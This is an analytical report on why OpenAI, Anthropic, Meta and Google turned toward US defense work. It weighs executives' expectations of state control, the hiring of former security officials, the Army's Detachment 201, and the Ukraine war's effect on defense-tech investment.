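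None of these texts came early enough to start the labs' turn toward defense work. At most, the writers recorded an idea that executives already held. OpenAI had changed its policy five months before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. Anthropic's government clause took effect the same month as the essay, so the company must have drafted it earlier. The commission reported after Meta had opened Llama to the military and Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, and *Superintelligence Strategy* came out after all four labs had changed their rules.

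### What executives wrote

OpenAI's leaders raised the idea of a government project before they changed their policy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post, *Governance of superintelligence*, proposing an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts, presumably including OpenAI's, could become part of.

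The post is the best evidence that the expectation came before the turn to defense work, since OpenAI dropped its military ban eight months later. But the post was about many governments acting together, and Altman called for global cooperation in his speech to the Beijing conference a few weeks later. A company preparing for an international inspectorate would gain little from working with one country's armed forces, and doing so might make other countries trust it less. The post makes it plausible that OpenAI's leaders expected to lose some control to governments, but it doesn't connect that expectation to the Defense Department.

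Dario Amodei came closer to making the connection in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits for medicine and economic development. In a section on peace and government, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A month later, Anthropic announced that defense agencies could use Claude through Palantir.

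Amodei's essay supports supplying democratic armies in order to strengthen democratic governments, which is a different motive from expecting the state to take control of AI. A lab acting on that expectation would be trying to secure a good position beforehand, and might do so without much admiring the government. The two motives could lead to different behavior in a dispute. A lab worried mainly about its own position would probably give way to keep it, while a lab that supplies the military on principle might refuse a use it considers undemocratic.

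Altman's hope that OpenAI would never have to decide whether to shoot down piloted aircraft is weaker evidence of this expectation. He evidently assumed that the government would decide, but most military suppliers assume the same.

The CDAO agreements also gave the labs access to officials and a chance to comment on the officials' plans for AI. A lab that expected the government to take charge would value this access highly, but an ordinary supplier to the department would too, so it is weak evidence that the labs expected this. The terms would be much better evidence if they included promises about a future emergency, such as a right to be consulted before the government restricted a model or took control of it.

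### Forms of control that governments have considered

The government could take some control of a lab without owning it. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 relied on purchases and voluntary testing, but officials went further in 2026. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Hegseth said the law would let the government compel the company to provide its technology on the department's terms. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline, Fortune (2026) reported.

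In hindsight, these events make the expectation of state control look reasonable, but they give less support to the belief that partners get better terms. Anthropic had held its CDAO agreement for seven months when Hegseth made his threat, which arose from a dispute within that relationship over how the department could use Claude. A lab without military customers would probably not have been in the meeting. Still, executives deciding in 2024 could not have known this, and a partner that accepted every demand might have fared better. It would be useful to know whether the Commerce Department treated similarly powerful models the same way when they came from labs on good terms with the military.

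Politicians also became interested in the government owning part of the companies. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was also interested (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). The next month, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

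Altman's suggestion is an example of offering the state something before it demands more. It would also be expensive. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in its stock market listing, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, 350 times the ceiling of a CDAO agreement. But a stake that size would not normally give the government control, and OpenAI's rivals would have to pay as well. Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of a related plan for companies to donate shares. The discussion took place in 2026, more than two years after OpenAI first changed its rules, so it reflects how Altman thought about the state by then and does not explain why he let in military customers in 2024.

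Working with the military would do little to protect a lab from some of these plans. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes government control, says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it, justified by jobs and shared wealth as well as security. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public ownership because he doesn't trust the people who run the labs. A government that wanted to share a lab's profits or curb its owners would have little reason to exempt one that worked with the military.

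### Nationalization in Anthropic's prospectus

Nolan lists "possible nationalization" and the Defense Department dispute among the political risks that stood out in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Keith Porcaro read an amended version two weeks later and thought it might have left out a related danger, that the government could take control of the company cheaply. The two accounts may be compatible, since a general warning about nationalization need not cover the method Porcaro had in mind.

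That method depends on how American law treats seized property. The Constitution lets the government take almost anything, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could buy out every shareholder for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and run the company as majority owner.

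Anthropic's share structure separates votes from money. A trust will hold one share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold another with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share carries a claim on profits. Porcaro argues that if the government seized only those two shares, it would control Anthropic and might owe far less than $1.4 trillion. A court might well object to such a novel method, or rule that the president needed Congress's approval, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after President Truman seized the steel mills. Engineers could also leave, and a seized lab would soon fall behind without them.

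That last risk gives the labs some protection whether or not they work for the military. It also helps explain why officials might prefer contracts to ownership, as Aschenbrenner expected. The share structure suggests that Anthropic worried more about investors taking control than about the government. Leaders preoccupied with government seizure would probably not have put so much power into two shares, unless their lawyers had overlooked the problem or considered it remote.

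The prospectus's warning that the state might take over is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected this in 2024, and even weaker evidence that they took defense work because of it. Anthropic wrote the prospectus after Hegseth's threat and the Commerce Department's order, when any careful lawyer would have warned investors about the government. Companies also commonly list a sprawling set of risks in such filings, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

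### Whether such talk is good for business

Executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons may believe the comparison, but they are also telling investors that they own something immensely valuable, engineers that no other job matters as much, and officials that they should pay attention to the labs. If this is why executives talk about national security, their forecasts of state control are part of the sales effort. The forecasts would then have helped the labs win defense work, but would not be the reason the labs sought it.

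The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, applies this reading to Anthropic. It argues that for five years, talk of catastrophe did the company little harm and set it apart as the lab that took safety seriously. The site points to an employee who joined because of that reputation. It adds that a prospectus is different, because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors in one.

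Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of the idea that its frightening forecasts were mainly for investors. If the forecasts raised the company's value, Anthropic should have emphasized them when selling shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that the prospectus's risk section was 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, and included threats to humanity. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because most of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing costs. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic thought too many warnings would put investors off, which counts against the idea that the forecasts were mainly for them.

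The talk also had political drawbacks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned in the filing that its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company interested only in its standing in Washington would probably have changed its message by then. But the drawbacks were much smaller in 2024, when Biden's officials were asking the labs for advice, so the company's persistence in 2026 is better evidence of its sincerity than of its reasons for entering defense.

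OpenAI and Anthropic made their first policy changes quietly. If they had wanted to impress investors with their importance to national security, they would have told investors about the changes. This is some evidence against that motive for those two decisions, but it does not favor the expectation of state control over other motives.

Private papers could show whether the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic really expected the government to take control of advanced AI or said so to win over investors and officials. If they did expect it, they should have discussed it in board meetings and planning documents in 2023 and early 2024, and considered how military customers would affect their position. If the subject appears only in fundraising material and approaches to officials, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Drafts of the contracts would also help, because a lab preparing for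 state control should have bargained for a say in what happened to its models and staff in a crisis, and been willing to accept less money or publicity to get it.

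## Security officials in the labs and executives in uniform

A lab that expects the government to become a large customer, a strict regulator or even its owner has good reason to hire former government officials. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited former defense and intelligence officials as they moved into defense work, and in 2025 executives from OpenAI and Meta joined the Army Reserve. Critics see a revolving door, in which people move between government and its suppliers and look after each other's interests. The dates of most of these appointments are public, so we can check whether the recruits brought about the labs' new policies or arrived afterwards to carry them out.

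### Officials who joined the labs

OpenAI's best-known recruit is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. He joined the board on 13 June 2024. OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as the reason for his appointment, including protecting its training computers and models, and did not mention sales to the armed forces. Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed on 28 May.

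Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine critical of military spending, argued that the appointment would help make military AI seem normal.

The security explanation is still credible. Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI's board that foreign spies could steal the company's secrets, and a former NSA director could help guard against that even if OpenAI had no military customers. The same is true of Dane Stuckey, who left Palantir in October 2024 to run information security at OpenAI. Lazzaro saw the move as part of a wider turn toward defense but conceded that, by itself, it could be just a new hire.

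Katrina Mulligan's job was much more clearly connected to defense sales. According to The Lever's investigation, *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*, OpenAI hired her in February 2024 as head of national security partnerships, a role that includes structuring agreements with the Defense Department. Her last government post was chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*.

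A timeline in Claw Times, based on the same investigation, dates three more OpenAI hires to August 2024. Sasha Baker, who had worked at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, took a job in national security policy. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz came from the Commerce Department's office for chip subsidies. The three hires' backgrounds suggest that OpenAI wanted help with infrastructure as well as the military. Fourteen months later, the company asked the government to extend a chip tax credit to data centers.

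At Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council. Joel Meyer, who leads sales to civilian federal agencies, had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS, joined the trust that selects Anthropic's directors. He had served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Defense Department, and Anthropic said his experience would help it deal with AI's effects on global security.

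On 27 August 2025, six weeks after its CDAO award, Anthropic announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists the members, who include Fontaine, a former acting defense secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Another member, Jon Tester, had chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense budget. Two others, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, sit on the US-China commission that had urged Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI companies. Anthropic said the council would help it find uses for its models in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and help set standards for responsible use. The council could also help Anthropic lock in a place in a rich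 market, which is how Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described its purpose.

| Date | Person | Earlier position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the Army secretary | Head of national security partnerships, OpenAI |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and Cyber Command | Board member, OpenAI |
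| August 2024 | Sasha Baker | Defense Department and National Security Council | National security policy, OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz | Commerce Department's chip subsidy office | Staff, OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Dane Stuckey | Head of information security, Palantir | Head of information security, OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Four technology executives | Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab | Part-time lieutenant colonels, Army Reserve |
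| August 2025 | Eleven advisers | Congress, defense, intelligence and nuclear agencies | Advisory council, Anthropic |

In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes such moves, counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. These totals overstate the link with defense, because they include people from the Treasury, the Justice Department and other civilian agencies. Biden's term also ended in January 2025, so many senior officials were looking for work while the labs were growing fast.

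### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, four technology executives took their oaths as the first members of Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit named after the HTTP status code for "created". They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer and by then an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they would advise senior leaders part-time while keeping their civilian careers.

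All four became lieutenant colonels, a rank that is senior in an ordinary unit but fairly junior inside the Pentagon. They took a two-week training course, partly online. An Army spokesman said they would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like other reservists, which comes to about 38 days. Computer Weekly reports a much lighter commitment of roughly 120 hours a year, some of it remote, and says the Army had ruled out sending them to a war zone. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, later called them "deployable assets".

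The idea predated the second Trump administration. Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025) reports that the defense secretary's office had suggested it to the armed services about 18 months earlier. Brynt Parmeter, the Defense Department's chief talent officer, developed it after meeting Sankar at a conference in early 2024. Sankar then helped recruit the other three.

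The Army swore the executives in before deciding what they would work on. A spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "broader conceptual things", such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills. A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited them with influencing work on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and drone defense. The Army has not said who advised on which subject. Weil was an OpenAI executive when he joined the unit, and OpenAI was then working with Anduril on drone defense, so it matters whether he advised the Army on that subject. He has since left OpenAI.

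### Conflicts of interest

Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the officers would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Defense Department. On 1 July Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The group compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox" in its letter, which MeriTalk quoted.

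In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said the officers had to withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests and file confidential financial disclosures. Lawyers reviewed each task, and the law barred the officers from choosing suppliers. Miller said Sankar could not work on any AI program as a reservist.

Both accounts can be true, because the Army's rules cover the officers' work in uniform, while Military.com described their work for their employers. Bosworth, for example, could still help Meta sell a headset for soldiers even though he could not help the Army choose one.

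The rules work best when a particular contract is at stake. An officer who persuades generals to use AI for planning repairs helps every AI company, including his own, without taking part in a purchase. He also meets people other suppliers might wait months to see.

The unit's defenders also have a good argument. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing technical experts into a slow bureaucracy, though nearly all disliked how the Army had introduced the program. Miller argued that soldiers respond differently to an adviser who wears the uniform and shares their conditions. The pay was little incentive, since a new part-time officer of that rank earns about $10,000 a year, and Sankar, who promised to donate his pay, had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024.

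An Army spokesman also said there was "plenty of precedent", according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*. In 1942, for example, the Army made William Knudsen a lieutenant general to oversee war production. But Knudsen had already given up the presidency of General Motors, whereas the members of Detachment 201 kept their jobs.

### From technology companies into the administration

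People also moved from the technology industry into government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names several in the second Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in military suppliers. Michael Dodd, an assistant defense secretary who also advises a venture capital firm, told companies that if they moved quickly, "the Department's checkbook is open".

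Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the second-highest civilian post in the Army. As of his confirmation hearing in May 2025, he planned to keep Anduril stock he valued at $250,000 to $500,000 (The Intercept, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a "textbook conflict of interest" and demanded that he sell the stock. The job includes helping manage a $186 billion budget and more than 100,000 contracts a year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Demands Army Under Secretary Nominee Divest Stock Holdings in Anduril*, 2025).

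None of these officials came from a frontier lab, though Anduril and Scale AI both had partnerships with one. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, led Trump's cost-cutting drive in early 2025, but xAI had no military restriction to drop. Trump's appointees may have made the Defense Department a more eager buyer, but they took office too late to have caused the first changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Officials with a background in technology were not necessarily friendly to every lab. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in defense technology, clashed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies.

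### Whether the people or the policy came first

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use a month before it hired Mulligan and five months before Nakasone joined the board. Neither can have caused the change unless one of them was already advising the company informally. But hiring a senior official often takes months, so OpenAI may well have been talking to Mulligan while it rewrote the policy. If so, the policy change and the appointment were probably parts of one plan, because a company that wants to sell to the Defense Department needs rules that allow it and someone to negotiate.

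Anthropic's advisory council came more than 14 months after the company added its government clause. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic had been working with the CIA since at least late 2023. If he is right, the relationship began before both the clause and the council.

All nine former Biden officials at Meta came from the State Department or the White House, so Meta apparently opened Llama to the armed forces without hiring senior Biden appointees from the Defense Department. The count leaves out career officers and people from earlier administrations, whom Meta may have hired.

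The hires came before the main contracts. Mulligan had been at OpenAI for ten months when it announced its partnership with Anduril, and for 16 months when it won its CDAO agreement. Baker had also joined by October 2024, when OpenAI described its new procedure for vetting national security work. The former officials therefore probably helped turn a general permission into business.

### What the former officials could contribute

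They knew how the government buys things. Newcomers had a lot to learn, and few of the AI companies in Bowne's survey had found the defense market easy to enter. Two weeks before the Defense Department announced OpenAI's award, Mulligan said she was working on projects with the department, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defense industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI has continued to seek such people, including a "senior government cyber leader" in one job notice.

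It is harder to show that this expertise won OpenAI better terms. Google and xAI, which both ranked below Meta in the count of former Biden officials, received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling only four weeks later. Poulson also found that the department had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by spring 2026.

Security clearances are a more practical advantage. Staff need them to work with classified information, and getting one can take many months. In its 2026 agreement for classified networks, OpenAI promised to provide cleared engineers to help the government and to involve cleared safety researchers. But a company can get clearances for its existing engineers, so the need for clearances is a weak reason to put a general on the board.

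Of the advantages these hires bring, critics worry most about their contacts. OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment, a $3.5 million contract for training staff to use AI, came from Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's questions about how it had handled the possible conflict of interest. There is no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, and the sum is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

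Weil's role in Detachment 201 probably did not help OpenAI win its CDAO agreement, even though the Defense Department announced the agreement three days after he took his oath. Officials chose OpenAI through a competition and must have been close to a decision before the ceremony. Anthropic's experience also suggests that contacts have limited value, since its well-connected council could not stop the department from designating the company a supply-chain risk six months later.

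Former officials may also have changed what people inside the labs considered normal, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict. For example, Baker said in 2026 that people using AI in defense would have to keep applying what the Pentagon calls "appropriate human judgment" (Nextgov, *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*, 2026). The phrase doesn't specify how much a person must decide, so it gives commanders more freedom than a rule that someone must approve every strike.

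The best evidence of persuasion inside a lab comes from OpenAI's dispute with its staff over its 2026 agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Baker and Mulligan both spoke at a company meeting about the deal. The Information describes Mulligan, Sam Altman and a safety researcher trying to calm employees' concerns. Former officials were helping to defend the policy two years after OpenAI adopted it. That may explain how the company continued defense work despite opposition, but not why it started.

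Former Palantir employees may have spread the company's attitudes in a similar way. Stuckey and McGrew had both worked there, and Poulson reports that Anthropic hired another former employee, Steve Sloss, to pitch its models to intelligence agencies. In an essay for The Free Press about joining Detachment 201, Sankar wrote that a decade earlier it would have been "unthinkable" for so many technology leaders to side openly with the military. But executives choose whom to hire and which invitations to accept, so these appointments may reflect an earlier change in their own attitudes.

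Former officials can also make a lab more careful. A lawyer such as Christopher Fonzone, who was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence before joining Anthropic's council, is more likely than an engineer to know what surveillance the law already permits. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although 11 security and public policy veterans were advising it.

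## The Ukraine war, investors and opinion in Silicon Valley

Some investors trace the technology industry's friendlier view of the military to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in October 2024 that the war had "changed everything about how young people think" about the Defense Department's work. *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says ‘Ukraine changed everything’* (Mathews, 2024) also reports that she used to get "laughed out of rooms" for asking whether companies sold to the department.

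There is decent evidence that the war in Ukraine helped defense start-ups win over investors, but much weaker evidence that it influenced OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google. If the war did greatly change opinion in Silicon Valley, the industry had already dropped many of its objections to defense work when the frontier labs rewrote their rules.

### How the war could have changed minds

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Bay Area became wary of the government during the Vietnam War, and the war in Iraq hardened that attitude. An engineer who refused military work in those years could believe that doing so spared civilians. But Ukraine was a democracy under attack from a much larger neighbor and had wide sympathy in the United States, so refusing to help defend it could look like abandoning civilians.

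Commercial technology was also very visible in the fighting. Ukrainian forces got internet access from SpaceX's Starlink satellites, analyzed data with Palantir's software and attacked with cheap drones. In Sifted's *How Ukraine changed defence tech*, Deborah Fairlamb, whose venture capital firm focuses on Ukraine, describes "$500 drones that can take out a $5m tank".

A company much smaller than Lockheed Martin can build a $500 drone. Fang explains in *Silicon Valley Goes To War* that venture capitalists had avoided defense partly because they couldn't see themselves competing with established contractors in a business that favored insiders. Once start-ups' products had worked in a real war, more investors might back them, some founders would get rich, and engineers might come to see defense as an ordinary career. AI labs hire from the same pool of engineers, so the new attitude would eventually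 reach them too.

This reasoning is incomplete, because someone can support arming Ukraine and still object to selling AI to the Defense Department, which may use it in a war that person opposes.

### Founders and investors

Luke Allen and Steven Simoni sold their restaurant-technology start-up to DoorDash a few days before Russia invaded Ukraine. Allen then began designing virtual-reality software to train Ukrainian soldiers to use anti-tank weapons. He later persuaded Simoni to help him build a gun turret that could shoot down drones like those Russia was sending against Ukraine's infrastructure. Mathews (2024) notes in *Silicon Valley startups are invading the military market* that both men had served in the Navy, so the war probably gave them an idea for a product rather than overcoming an objection to military work.

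Venture capital firms raise money from outside investors, and their agreements with those investors may forbid them to back weapons companies. Simoni also said in 2024 that he had seen many of these agreements amended, and that some firms were reading theirs more loosely. The amendments are better evidence than a general remark about the mood, because a firm has to persuade its investors before it can amend an agreement.

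Y Combinator, the start-up program that launched Airbnb and DoorDash, changed more slowly. Billy Thalheimer, whose company builds electric seagliders for military and other uses, attended in 2021 and noticed "a real stigma against defense tech", according to San Jose Inside. Y Combinator funded its first weapons company, Ares Industries, in August 2024, two and a half years after the invasion and seven months after OpenAI dropped its military ban. Fang reports that Ares planned low-cost anti-ship missiles for a possible war with China over Taiwan, rather than for Ukraine.

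Even people who credit the war in Ukraine for the shift toward defense repeatedly mention China. Boyle said that one company had told her, "Xi Jinping is setting our product strategy." *'Better put some chips down or you're going to miss out'* (Gordon, 2025) describes a conference where speakers pointed to rising conflict, including the war in Ukraine, but consistently named China as the threat. Megan Milam, an Anduril executive, described the previous decade as a shift from the war on terror to competition with China. The war in Ukraine seems to have convinced investors that cheap, software-driven weapons worked, while competition with China gave them reason to expect the United States to buy many of them.

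Some causes of the change had nothing to do with either country. A panel that Fortune covered in July 2024 discussed rising nationalism and growing conservatism in Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir, thought investors were also running out of ideas for consumer apps. He said of the consumer internet in 2018 that "the big ideas have been tried". By 2025, Simoni was describing something close to a fear of missing out, saying that with conflict rising, a venture investor had "better put some chips down".

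Most of these people stood to gain if others believed the taboo on military work was gone. Boyle had backed Anduril, and Milam and Simoni both worked for weapons companies. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, had a similar interest when he said that the days of Silicon Valley shunning military work "are completely over", in remarks quoted by RFE/RL.

Polls of technology workers or founders using the same question before and after February 2022 would be more reliable evidence of a change in opinion. Most respondents to Bowne's survey of AI companies viewed the Defense Department favorably, but the survey can't show a change because it was conducted only once.

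### What the investment figures show

Investment in defense technology grew sharply, but mostly too late to explain the labs' first moves. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted $27.2 billion in 2024 and $49.1 billion in 2025, according to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026). CB Insights, another data company, uses a narrower definition and counted $7.3 billion and $17.9 billion for the same years.

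An earlier PitchBook count, published by Javaheri (2025) in *Vertical Snapshot*, goes back to 2019. Its 2024 total is $37.9 billion, over $10 billion more than the later figure, so the two counts can't be joined into one series. The table gives all three in billions of dollars.

| Year | PitchBook, as of August 2025 | PitchBook, as of January 2026 | CB Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.9 | – | – |
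| 2020 | 20.7 | – | – |
| 2021 | 50.9 | – | – |
| 2022 | 34.1 | – | – |
| 2023 | 28.1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37.9 | 27.2 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 28.4 (first half) | 49.1 | 17.9 |

In the longer series, investment peaked in the year before the invasion, then fell by a third in 2022 and by another 18 percent in 2023. An OpenAI executive considering the military ban in late 2023 would have seen two years of falling investment.

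That comparison is a little unfair to the Ukraine explanation, because venture capital of every kind was falling at the time. An earlier edition of *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2024) put the defense totals almost flat, at $35.8 billion for 2022 and $34.9 billion for 2023. Defense may have held up better than other fields because of the war, but steady investment in a bad market is much less than the rush of money that people now remember.

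PitchBook's category is also broad enough to include companies that sell mainly to civilians but whose products have military uses. In the 12 months before the July 2024 edition, the category's largest segment was renewable energy and storage, with $4.4 billion. A year later it was advanced computing and software, with $16.5 billion. Some of the growth therefore reflects the AI boom, which the labs themselves helped cause. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights credited the 2025 record partly to AI with both civilian and military uses.

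PitchBook also revises its totals. *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives PitchBook's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as a record $19.8 billion, up from about $17 billion a year earlier. But Javaheri had put that earlier quarter at $9.3 billion. Investment rose by about 16 percent or more than doubled, depending on which figure is used for the first quarter of 2025.

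Narrower counts show that the money went to few companies. Crunchbase, which also tracks start-up funding, counted $3 billion in defense tech funding in 2024, up 11 percent. Fulco reports in *VC-Backed Defense Tech Funding Rose 11% To $3 Billion In 2024* that Anduril raised half of it. The other companies together raised about $1.5 billion, compared with about $2.7 billion for the whole field in 2023.

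The war's influence on investors should be clearest in counter-drone technology, since Ukraine had demonstrated the need for it every day. Javaheri puts investment in the field at $21.2 million for 2023, $59.8 million for 2024 and $324.9 million for the first half of 2025. Investors did eventually respond to the war, but they put very little into the field in 2023, the war's second year. Saltzman also said that Ukraine had fundamentally changed how venture capitalists saw defense, but he described mainstream firms as dropping their ethical objections in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had changed their rules by then.

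### Anduril and Palantir as examples

Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, founded Anduril in 2017. Investors valued the company at $14 billion in 2024, $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion by July 2026. The two later valuations came after all four labs had changed their rules.

Palantir's defense business was growing long before the invasion. The Bulletin reports that the company's revenue from defense contracts rose an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade and that it became profitable in 2022. Palantir joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, eight months after OpenAI changed its policy. Its success is more likely to have influenced Meta and Google, which changed their rules later, than to have prompted OpenAI's first step.

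Palantir also partnered with Anthropic, and Anduril with OpenAI. These partnerships help explain how the two labs entered defense work, but both labs had changed their rules months earlier.

A lab that envied these companies may have been attracted more by their valuations than by their sales. Fang cites an industry group's finding that less than 1 percent of the defense budget goes to the top 100 venture-backed defense companies. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble". Garfinkle reports that some young defense companies were selling shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue. High valuations could still tempt a lab that needed to raise billions from investors.

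### What the labs' leaders said

The leaders of the frontier labs rarely named Ukraine in their best-known explanations for taking on defense work. OpenAI did not mention it in its October 2024 national security statement. When Google changed its principles in February 2025, it cited an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", which could include a war in Europe or just as easily mean rivalry with China. Andrew Bosworth of Meta said in June 2025 that "the tides have turned" and credited a patriotism in Silicon Valley that he said people had underestimated.

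Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the clearest exception. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defense of democracy. He also told CBS News that Anthropic had worked with the military because the country needed defending from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia". He was explaining the company's history during a dispute with the Defense Department, when he had a strong reason to show that he supported the armed forces. The written statement came 20 months after Anthropic added its government clause.

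In June 2024, Anthropic's examples of acceptable government work included warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The company may have had Ukraine in mind, since American intelligence agencies had given that kind of warning before Russia invaded.

Unlike a start-up that makes gun turrets, the labs could offend ordinary consumers by taking defense work. ChatGPT had a mass market. When Oura, which makes wearable health trackers, expanded its work with the Defense Department in 2025, users attacked it on social media. But the labs depended less on venture firms with rules against weapons. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, already sold to the Defense Department themselves. Softer opinion among venture capitalists would therefore have mattered much more to Allen and Simoni than to Sam Altman.

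### Trigger or background

The war did not trigger the labs' turn toward defense work, because OpenAI kept its ban on military use for more than 22 months after the invasion. OpenAI may have had little to offer an army before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but it kept the ban for another ten months after that. A lack of useful models also doesn't explain why Meta banned military use of Llama 2, which armies might have wanted, 17 months into the war.

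By the time the labs acted, executives would also have found it harder than in 2022 to use sympathy for Ukraine to make the moral case for defense work to reluctant staff. The war in Gaza began three months before OpenAI changed its policy, and it drove some technology workers to protest against their employers' military ties.

The war is much more plausible as a background condition. It gave executives a respectable example of military technology protecting people, and it helped create the start-ups and investors that later surrounded the labs. But most of the labs would probably have turned toward defense work without it. Google's managers were already seeking defense contracts in 2019, and Meta had commercial reasons to promote Llama to the government.

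The war's influence is clearest in OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril. OpenAI chose defense against drones for its first public project with a weapons maker, almost three years into a war that had made drones notorious. Iran's attack on Israel that April had also shown the danger of drones, so Ukraine may not have been the only inspiration. Without these conflicts, OpenAI might still have looked for a military partner, but it would have found it harder to present the work as saving soldiers' lives.

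## Petitions, dismissals and surveys of AI workers

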